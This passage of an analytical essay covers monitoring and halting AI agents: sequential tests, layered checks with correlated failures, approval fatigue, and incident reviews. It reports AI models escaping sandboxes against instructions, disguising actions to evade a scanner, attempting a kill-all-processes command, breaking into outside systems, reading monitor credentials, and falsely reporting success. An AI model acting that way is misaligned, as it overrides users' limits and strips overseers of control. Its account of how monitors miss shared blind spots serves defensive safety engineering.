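False alarms build up over a long session here too. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives this as the reason a test designed for a fixed amount of data should not be reused on a continuing stream.

A result that Jean Ville published in 1939 limits the problem. Let M_t be the product of the likelihood ratios up to step t, starting from M₀ = 1. If the session is harmless, M_t behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. Ville's inequality states that

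P(M_t ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For α = 1%, the chance that the gambler ever reaches $100 is at most 1%, however long the game lasts. If it were higher, a gambler who quit at $100 would leave with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same inequality for auditors who choose their next test after seeing the results so far.

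In the worked run, M_t is about 49 at step 11, so a monitor with a limit of 100 would not yet have raised an alarm. The CUSUM is faster because it discards the early evidence of harmless behaviour, but Ville's guarantee then no longer applies. With h = 5, the CUSUM has roughly a 19% chance of a false alarm in a harmless session of 200 steps. Raising h to about 8 would reduce that chance to 1% but increase the average detection delay from 10 steps to 16.

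Ville's limit also requires the correct likelihood ratios, which developers have to estimate in practice. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to estimate these ratios from the scores that a second model gave after each step of an agent's work. They then used the estimates to try to stop runs that would end in a wrong answer. With a variant of Ville's threshold, the false-alarm rate exceeded the permitted level on some datasets.

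Their remedy is to calibrate on whole runs. They record the highest value that M_t reaches in each successful run and set the threshold near the top of those values. This controls false alarms over the entire run, because a successful run triggers an alarm only if its maximum crosses the threshold. The method needs at least 299 successful runs to give 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%. On one set of questions, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%, it caught 78% of failing runs and wrongly stopped 31% of successful ones. A threshold calibrated the same way on the raw scores caught only 36% of failing runs and wrongly stopped 12% of successful ones.

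### Results on agents

Failed runs are easier to collect than dangerous ones, so most tests of these methods measure whether an agent completes its task. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) monitored an agent on 361 desktop computer tasks. The agent failed 71 and claimed success in 64 of those, so its own reports gave little warning of failure.

CURA is a CUSUM (cumulative sum) monitor that tracks six signals, including unexpected changes on the screen, the amount of text produced and phrases such as "not working" in the agent's reasoning. With a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, it detected 42.3% of failures, a median of 31 steps before the run ended, and wrongly flagged 6.6% of successful runs. Over all 361 tasks, those rates would mean about 30 correct alarms and 19 false ones. A monitor that only counted tokens did nearly as well. In a direct comparison at the same permitted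 rate, it detected 34% of failures, while CURA detected 41%.

Kumar and colleagues calibrated the threshold on successful runs alone, so they did not need failed runs, which are scarce. As a result, the guarantee limits false alarms but not misses. CURA was weak at detecting failures that happened quickly and without visible struggle.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, measured how much time such methods need by comparing a monitor that accumulates evidence with one that judges each step separately. The accumulating monitor detected 9 percentage points more failures when at most three steps remained after the trouble began, and 40 points more when at least nine did. In another research project's collection of failures, 61% ended within three steps and 6.9% lasted nine or more. The monitor detected only 4.8% of the failures in that collection.

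Thresholds also transferred badly between models. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one small model and applied it to another doing the same tasks, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and ranked runs no better than chance. It worked well after recalibration on the new model. Where an exact check was possible, such as recomputing a total from the tool results, the check caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% with a false-alarm rate of 17%.

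There is also evidence against using sequential tests at all. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared E-valuator with a single calibrated threshold that raises an alarm the first time a score crosses it. The simpler method was competitive on maths problems and harmful conversations, and it raised alarms earlier. The earlier alarms may be partly an artefact, because the researchers averaged the delay only over the failures each method caught, and a method that catches mainly obvious failures will look fast.

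The single threshold also worked better because each score already reflected earlier events. The model that produced the scores read the whole conversation up to the current step. A company can therefore use a formula to accumulate evidence or have the monitor read the history. The second option depends on how well the monitor interprets what it reads. Schirmer and colleagues found that a monitor trained for the task caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset, while a general-purpose monitor caught fewer than 80% in another.

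### OpenAI's trajectory monitor

OpenAI chose to have a monitor read the history. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes problems with an internal model that could work unattended for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

In one case, a user told the model to report its results only on an internal channel, but it spent about an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, found one, and published the results on a public site. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. In another case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to reach something private, and the model disguised its next attempt so the scanner would not recognise it. The intention was clear from the sequence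 of actions, but the scanner judged each action separately.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, because its models had become worse at this as sessions grew. It also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If the monitor finds any, it can pause the session until the user reviews the alarm.

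The evidence that the monitor works comes from the replay test mentioned earlier, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of sessions, the share of misaligned actions caught or the false-alarm rate. Because of randomness and gaps in the reconstructed environments, the model also did not always attempt the same action again, so when the monitor flagged nothing in a replay, there may have been no misaligned action to catch.

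One of the missed actions OpenAI classed as low-severity was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out. This should count as a serious miss for a preventive interrupt, since the monitor let the command through and only luck prevented the harm.

OpenAI restored limited access and observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published. It made the first version deliberately cautious and has been tuning it since to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

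### Waiting for confirmation

A system that accumulates evidence over several steps can stop earlier than any single step would justify. Designers sometimes do the opposite to avoid false alarms, and delay a stop until the system has confirmed the danger. An Uber test vehicle worked this way when it killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the vehicle's data to reconstruct the seconds before the car hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car approached at about 45 mph, and its software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

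| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
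| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever Uber's software changed the object's classification, it ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. Those positions would have shown the object moving steadily across the road, whatever its classification. A CUSUM also returns to zero, but only when the evidence points towards safety, whereas Uber's software discarded evidence of danger because the classification had changed.

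At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency and began what Uber called *action suppression*. It held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB it added this delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The concern was reasonable. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car, although the NTSB does not attribute these to unneeded braking.

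The alert sounded a second after the suppression began, as the software planned a gradual slowdown. The software was not designed to brake as hard as it could just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The operator, who had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The Volvo had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, but Uber's design switched it off whenever the self-driving software was in control. Uber and Volvo believed the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision in 17 variations and reducing the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These are Volvo's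 own results, and they assume the sensors worked perfectly.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It also found that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them removed a layer of safety. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision. Uber also made Volvo's warning and braking systems available while its own software was driving.

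### The time available

A stop prevents harm only if

t_detect + t_decide + t_halt < t_harm

where t_harm is the time from the start of the danger until the harm occurs. Any wait for confirmation is part of t_decide.

In Tempe, t_harm was 5.6 seconds from the first detection. Uber had limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, a car at 44.7 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, which it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. This left about 3.5 seconds to recognise the emergency and decide to brake. The software took 4.4 seconds to recognise it, so it was already too late for a full stop within its own limits, and the suppression added another second.

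Harder braking might still have helped. When the suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. According to police measurements, it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had acted instantly. It covered about 19 metres during the one-second suppression.

Software agents often have an advantage over moving cars here, because a gate can hold a command before it starts, while a car keeps moving as its software processes data. The time to harm starts only when the gate lets the command through, so the company can take ten seconds or an hour to confirm a suspicion, and the only downside is the delay.

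The advantage disappears once a command is running. Suppose the agent is copying a customer table of 10 million rows at 50,000 rows a second. If the company takes 30 seconds to detect the copying, 10 to decide and 5 to halt it, the agent will have copied 2.25 million rows. Waiting another 60 seconds for confirmation would raise this to 5.25 million. Stopping late still protects the remaining rows, so halting can be worthwhile even when the condition fails for the first rows.

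For a cumulative test, t_detect is the number of steps the test needs multiplied by the time per step. If the CUSUM in the worked example needs 10 steps and the agent acts every 5 seconds, detection takes 50 seconds on average, which is too long if the third step is irreversible. Some newer monitors therefore try to predict unsafe behaviour. *ProbGuard* (2025) estimates the probability that a run will stay safe from its current state and intervenes when this falls below a limit set by the user. *DreamGuard* (2026) scores both the immediate danger of a proposed action and the risk built up over the trajectory, and is designed to hold or block the first step that would cause actual harm.

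A system can also respond mildly while it waits. Uber's car could have sounded its alert and begun to slow when the suppression started. A coding agent's monitor can pause the session at the first serious suspicion and then take longer to confirm it, provided the pause also stops anything the agent has already started.

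## Why several layers can fail together

Three independent checks that each miss 10% of dangerous commands would all miss the same command only 0.1% of the time. Real checks are rarely that independent. If all three rely on the same out-of-date list of live databases, they will all miss a command that deletes a customer table in a database missing from the list, and so will a fourth check that uses the list.

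In *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand divides the explanation of such a failure into the *root cause*, which is why one item failed, and the *coupling factor*, which is why the others failed with it. In one example, two pressure sensors miss high pressure because solids have plugged the pipe connection they share. In the customer-table example, the root cause is the out-of-date list and the coupling factor is that every check reads it. The company can correct the list or give one check another way to identify live databases, which would also help the next time the list is wrong.

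### The beta-factor model

The *beta-factor model* assumes that a share β of each layer's failures comes from causes that strike all the layers at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. It is the preferred model in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. If each of n layers misses a share m of dangerous actions, then

chance that all n layers miss ≈ βm + ((1 − β)m)ⁿ

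With three layers, m = 0.1 and β = 0.1, this gives 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.07%. That is more than ten times the 0.1% expected if the layers failed independently.

| Layers, each missing 10% | Independent | β = 1% | β = 10% | β = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.08% | 1.81% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 1.07% | 2.05% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.10% | 1.00% | 2.00% |

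βm doesn't depend on the number of layers, so adding layers can't push the miss rate below it. At β = 10%, going from three layers to ten lowers the miss rate only from 1.07% to 1.00%, while keeping three layers and halving β lowers it to 0.59%. Common causes raise the miss rate of a 2-of-3 rule less, from 2.8% to about 3.3%, because the rule already lets through any action that two checks miss.

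IEC 61508 includes a checklist of about 40 questions for estimating β, about topics such as physical separation, different technologies and staff training. The resulting estimate is between 0.5% and 5% for the component that makes the decision, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the valves or switches that carry out the decision.

Field data suggest higher values. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. Among shutdown valves, 68 of the 279 dangerous failures that automatic tests had not detected were part of a common-cause event. The researchers proposed β values of 11% to 20% for different types of equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in a 2013 industry handbook. For a given type of equipment, some installations had no common-cause failures and others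 had a great many, so an average β may be badly wrong for a particular site.

The model is also crude. It assumes that a shared cause disables every layer, but two of a company's three checks might use the same language model while the third does not. It also holds m fixed, so a lower β implies more independent failures, whereas removing a shared cause would eliminate the misses it produced. If the company removed the shared cause in the three-layer example, each check would miss 9%, and all three would miss only 0.07%.

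### Programs and models that make the same mistakes

Software checks can fail together even when they were written separately. Physical safeguards can fail because a valve corrodes or a detector gets damp, but a software check usually misses an action because of something about the action itself, and every other check has to evaluate the same action.

Engineers tried to avoid this with *N-version programming*, in which separate programmers each write a version of the same program and the versions vote on the result. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions written from one specification, and each went through a million automated tests, according to Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software. They rejected independence at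 the 99% confidence level, though only for the particular problem their programmers had solved. The individual versions were extremely reliable, according to *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), but they still failed on the same inputs.

It's hard to prove by testing that layers fail independently, because good layers rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs. Even showing with 95% confidence that three checks jointly miss less than 0.1% of dangerous actions would take about 3,000 dangerous examples without a single joint miss. With the 52 real overeager actions in Anthropic's test set for auto mode, a perfect result would show only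 that the joint miss rate is below about 5.6%.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. In a second set, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

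Models from the same company agreed more, but on the set of 71 the difference was only about 2 percentage points after adjusting for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more, with predicted agreement rising from 60% to about 74% when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Some of that increase could come from errors in the answer key, since good models would then choose the same correct answer and be marked wrong. But if the pattern is real, buying a better monitor from a different company may not make its errors much less like the agent's.

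The 60% is not a β. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, and two yes-or-no checks that both miss an action always give the same wrong answer. A more suitable measure is *error consistency*, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extend to questions with more than two answers:

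κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two checks agree on a command when both are right or both are wrong about it. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of dangerous commands would agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). If they agree on 90% in a test, then κ is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44, and both checks miss 5% of dangerous commands instead of 1%. In the beta-factor model, this corresponds to a β of about 47%.

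Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models judge similar models more leniently. Nine models marked other models' written answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although on the multiple-choice version the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A monitor may therefore overlook the mistakes that a similar agent makes. Auto mode's classifier is a Claude model that checks Claude. Withholding the agent's prose from the classifier stops the agent from persuading it, but doesn't remove any blind spots the two models share.

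Kim and colleagues also simulated a case that resembles a stack of checks, in which twenty employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, so shared mistakes explain only part of the gap.

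Neither study tested monitors on agents' actions, and both used models that are now well behind the best. Their results are good reason to doubt that checks fail independently, but a company still has to measure how often its own checks miss the same actions.

### Running one monitor several times

A language model can give different answers to the same input, so a company might run the same monitor ten times on a command and stop the command if any run flags it. This helps only with commands that the monitor sometimes catches.

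Suppose a monitor catches 85 of 100 dangerous commands every time, never catches 5, and catches the other 10 in half of its runs. A single run misses 10% of the commands on average. If ten runs were independent, they would all miss a given command about once in ten billion times. The actual rate is just over 5%, because every run misses the same five commands.

| Runs | Missed if runs were independent | Missed in this example |
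|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6.25% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.01% |

In general, if the monitor misses command i with probability mᵢ, the chance that all n runs miss is the average of mᵢⁿ over the commands. This is never lower than the average miss rate raised to the power n, and the two are equal only if every command is equally hard. The runs in the example are independent for any one command, but they are dependent overall because some commands are harder than others.

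If the monitor's false alarms are random, repetition also multiplies false stops, just as adding more rules does.

Repeated runs are more useful as a test. The company can run the monitor ten times on each labelled dangerous example and see how the results vary. A second run or a lower threshold would help with examples that the monitor catches five times in ten, but those it never catches need a different monitor or a limit on what the agent can do.

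### What the layers have in common

Layers can share several things at once, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Shared by the layers | How they can fail together | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | The monitor accepts the same mistaken reasoning as the agent | Add a check that is not a language model |
| Training data | A new tool's commands are unfamiliar to every model | Write explicit rules for the new tool |
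| Visible information | Every check reads the same wrong label | Give one check another source of facts |
| Infrastructure | One setting or server failure disables several layers | Run and configure them separately |
| Person in control | One administrator can disable the gate, the log and the alarm | Require a second person's approval |

It is hard to tell from outside whether two models come from the same family or share training data. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A company that bought one as an agent and the other as a monitor would have had no obvious reason to suspect a common origin.

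Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. One outside partner had built all four tests, and a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which gave them a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. A model's own caution might count as a second layer behind the network barrier, but here it depended on the statement about internet access, which the misconfiguration had made false.

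When Anthropic later searched for such incidents, one method found what another had missed. Its first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set that also involved internet access. Staff found that set while gathering transcripts for METR, and it contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the screen flagged. The wider scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

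A single setting can disable both a safeguard and the record that would show it was off. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, one internal flag switched off both Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers and the logging of their alerts on platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. This lasted eleven months and covered about 133 million exchanges with some 50,000 contractors. Because the same flag disabled both layers, β, the share of failures with a common cause, was 100% for this traffic.

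Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan all the exchanges. It flagged 1,197, of which all but 62 came from company staff or security testing. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the test transcripts, and found no clearly malicious use. This is reassuring, although it relies on a single model to select what people read. Anthropic still raised its assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible", and said other problems of this kind were now more likely to exist.

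People can also disable several layers on purpose, as OpenAI did when it switched off safeguards for testing before the Hugging Face breach. If one person can turn off every layer, a single misjudgment by that person can make them all fail together, however different they are technically.

### When a safeguard causes the failure

Every added safeguard is another component that can fail or interfere with the rest. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* traces an outage on 11 December 2024 to a telemetry service that engineers had installed to improve reliability. The service was meant to give them a better view of the company's computing clusters by collecting measurements.

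The service made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the *control plane*, the part of the system that manages the cluster. Each request used more resources in a larger cluster, so the requests overwhelmed the control planes of most of the large clusters. OpenAI's products needed the control plane to look up one another's network addresses. When their stored addresses expired, the products lost contact with one another, and ChatGPT, the API and the video service Sora all failed.

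Two of the usual protections did not help. OpenAI had tried the service on a test cluster, but the problem appeared only in clusters above a certain size. The stored addresses kept everything running for a while, which hid the damage as the service spread to more clusters.

OpenAI's alarms alerted engineers at 3:13 pm, three minutes before customers noticed anything, and the engineers had identified the cause by 3:16. But they needed the control plane to remove the telemetry service, and it was too overloaded for them to access. Full recovery took until 7:38 pm. OpenAI promised more gradual rollouts, emergency access that works under any load, and products that can run for longer without the control plane. A stop for AI agents needs the same kind of protection, because a runaway agent could overload the system that staff would use to halt it.

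The beta-factor model helps show when another layer is worth this risk. With β at 10%, a fourth check lowers the joint miss rate from 1.07% to 1.01%. If agents issue 10 dangerous commands a week, the fourth check prevents about one miss every three years. If it also causes one outage a year, and an outage does as much damage as a miss, the company is better off without it. Safeguards can also interfere with each other, as Uber feared when it disabled Volvo's emergency braking in the Tempe car.

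### What different layers can add

If two checks miss command i with probabilities aᵢ and bᵢ, and their errors on any one command are independent, then

chance that both miss = a × b + Cov(aᵢ, bᵢ)

where a and b are the average miss rates. The covariance is positive when both checks struggle with the same commands, and negative when each is good at what the other finds hard. A pair of checks that miss entirely different commands never fails together, which is better than independence.

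A less accurate check can therefore be a better addition than a more accurate one if its misses are independent of the first check's. Suppose the company's first check misses 10% of dangerous commands. Adding a similar check that also misses 10% might leave 5% missed by both, as in the error-consistency example. Adding an independent check that misses 30% would leave only 3%.

For the customer table, it probably helps most if the checks use different information. One check could read the list of live databases while another looks at whether customers' orders are currently arriving in the database, so an out-of-date list would not affect the second check. Using different methods also helps, such as an exact rule about permitted destinations alongside a language model that judges the purpose of a command. A database credential that can't delete tables prevents the deletion even if every monitor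 classifies it as harmless. The credential can still fail if someone grants it the wrong permissions, but that mistake is unlikely to have the same cause as a classifier misreading a request.

After the incidents in its security tests, Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have relied on a single layer, the configuration of its sandboxes, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*. It added a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation. It now asks outside testers to verify the sandbox before they start and to monitor network traffic as well as the model's reasoning and actions.

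Someone has to build, calibrate and maintain each kind of check. Different checks also raise different false alarms, so together they block more harmless commands than similar checks do. Suppose two checks each wrongly flag 1% of harmless commands, and a flag from either one stops the command. Together they block 1.5% of harmless commands if they are similar and half of their false alarms coincide, compared with 1.99% if their errors are independent.

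Writing several versions of a program used to multiply its cost by roughly the number of versions. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that language models have made this much cheaper, and that people have begun to experiment with it again. But if one model writes all the versions, they are likely to share its misinterpretations of the specification, so the extra versions may add little diversity.

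Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to methods for making a model safe in the first place. They compare seven methods against seven conditions in which a method could fail. The three that fit most easily into current training are learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. According to their analysis, all three could fail if:

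- capabilities rise far beyond human level (for human ratings) or jump suddenly (for the other two);
- the model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned;
- narrow training on bad examples causes bad behaviour more widely;
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

Using all three together may therefore add much less safety than it seems to. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a method with different weaknesses, even if it fails more often alone. Some methods with fewer shared weaknesses carry a high *safety tax*: they make the system more expensive or less capable, which gives companies a reason to avoid them. Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate, where two AI systems argue before a judge, with changes to a model's internal representations. In their table, each covers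 most of the other's weaknesses, but both still depend on good behaviour carrying over to new situations. As far as they know, nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

Dung and Mai's ratings are theoretical judgments that they call exploratory, and some are inconsistent. In their table, they rate one method, in which people divide hard tasks among weaker AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. The table also can't be used to set a value for β, because two methods that could both fail under some condition won't necessarily fail on the same occasion. Dung and Mai leave monitoring out of their comparison but consider it a promising addition because it differs so much from training. That advantage shrinks if the monitor is a language model trained the same way as the agent.

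## People between the alarm and the stop

A person who approves actions or answers alarms is another layer, and shares few technical faults with a language model. How much safety this layer adds depends partly on what the system does while waiting for an answer.

Suppose a company's monitor raises an alarm on 89% of dangerous actions. Staff answer 70% of those alarms in time, and correctly recognise the danger in 90% of the ones they answer. If the system stops only after a person confirms the alarm, the company stops 0.89 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 56%, of dangerous actions. If the system stops automatically unless a person clears the alarm, the company stops 0.89 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.1), or 83%. Staff perform equally well in both cases, so the whole difference comes from alarms that nobody answers in time.

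A company can also do without the monitor and have the agent ask a person before every risky action. An unanswered request then does no harm, because the action waits. But the person receives many requests, nearly all of them harmless.

### Approval fatigue

People who have approved dozens of harmless requests tend to read the next one less carefully. Anthropic measured this *approval fatigue* in a study published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it had no effect.

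The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which lets us calculate how often each combination of decisions occurred.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

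If the company had required approval from both the tester and the classifier, it would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. That is a small gain for interrupting someone at every risky action. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Commands that were hard for the classifier to catch were apparently hard for people to catch too, so the human layer did not fail independently of the classifier.

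Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. A developer asked to approve 200 actions in one session would make three-quarters of those decisions after the fiftieth prompt. Some of the decline could come from differences between testers who reached 50 prompts and those who didn't, unless the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session.

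In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks, because if one command in 10,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive reviewer who refused only dangerous commands would approve 99.99%. Anthropic's comparison with plans is more useful. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole piece of work, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. But they also have more to disagree with in a plan, including matters of taste unrelated to safety.

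Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips checks. If a safeguard annoys people so much that they switch it off, it protects them less than its error rates suggest.

### How far the tester study can be trusted

The testers were working on somebody else's code in an environment built for the study, so they had nothing to lose if a table was deleted. A developer responsible for the customer table might recognise the production database's name at once. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual, and the command was meant to be obviously dangerous. The 13.6% figure is probably too low for an engineer working on a live system, but it would have to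 be wrong by a very large factor for manual approval to match the classifier.

Anthropic sells the product that won the comparison, and it published the study to explain why it was making that product the default. The classifier caught 89% of clearly dangerous commands, but in Anthropic's earlier test it caught 83% of real overeager actions, where the agent stretches a genuine request. The comparison also covers only misses. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, so the study can't show which method would interrupt ordinary work less.

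A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action at production-level severity that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This comparison avoids the artificial task, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A model also graded the harm. Because the sample contains only flagged sessions, the percentages would be misleading if the pipeline flagged one mode more readily.

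The results support asking people about fewer, larger decisions. Suppose the company's agents put 100,000 actions a day through a check, and a person needs 10 seconds to judge each one. Reviewing every action would take 278 hours a day. A classifier with auto mode's error rates would stop about 408 of them, and reviewing only those would take just over an hour. The reviewer would have time to read each one properly, but would still have to stay alert when 98% of the stops are false alarms.

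### Alarms before the Hugging Face breach

Unlike Anthropic's testers, who had seconds to judge a single command, OpenAI's staff had weeks to judge the agents that eventually broke into Hugging Face, and they received several warnings. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives enough detail to reconstruct what they knew and decided in 2026.

| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
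| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The activity continued in June |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation and the message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required |
| 4–6 July | An internal software service failed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and told its supplier about the flaw |
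| 7 July | No new warning | Resumed the cybersecurity evaluations |
| 11–13 July | No alert that led to a response, while agents broke into Hugging Face | The evaluations continued |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data had been affected |
| 19 July | The security tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC | Began stopping evaluation runs at 17:37 |
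| 20 July | Evidence linked OpenAI's agents to the breach | Blocked the evaluation from running and cut off network access |
| 23 July | Staff reported that all work with the model family had shut down | Locked away the models' weights |
| 25 July | The investigation continued | Stopped all training and use of the main model involved, and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Staff had found one more version of the model with a little traffic | Shut it down |

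The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach. Responders investigated it and correctly identified the source of the activity, but they misjudged how much it mattered. An evaluation that tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws naturally produces suspicious traffic, so the staff had a ready explanation for the alert.

The response of 5 July was much stronger, but it dealt more with the software service than with the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the wider meaning of the message board and the internet access was not yet understood. One team had seen both in May, and the June responders had traced activity to the message board, but the leaders handling the July incident did not know the board existed. They repaired the weaknesses they had found and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. Agents were on the internet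 again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

A slow response to an alarm can endanger the alarm system itself. On 19 July, responders took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, and in that time agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

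On the same day, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response and in the accompanying article that they "should have". "Should have" seems fairer for 27 June, since staff had by then traced the agents' activity to its source. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* likewise describes OpenAI as missing several warnings and failing to act on them.

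### Which safeguards were off

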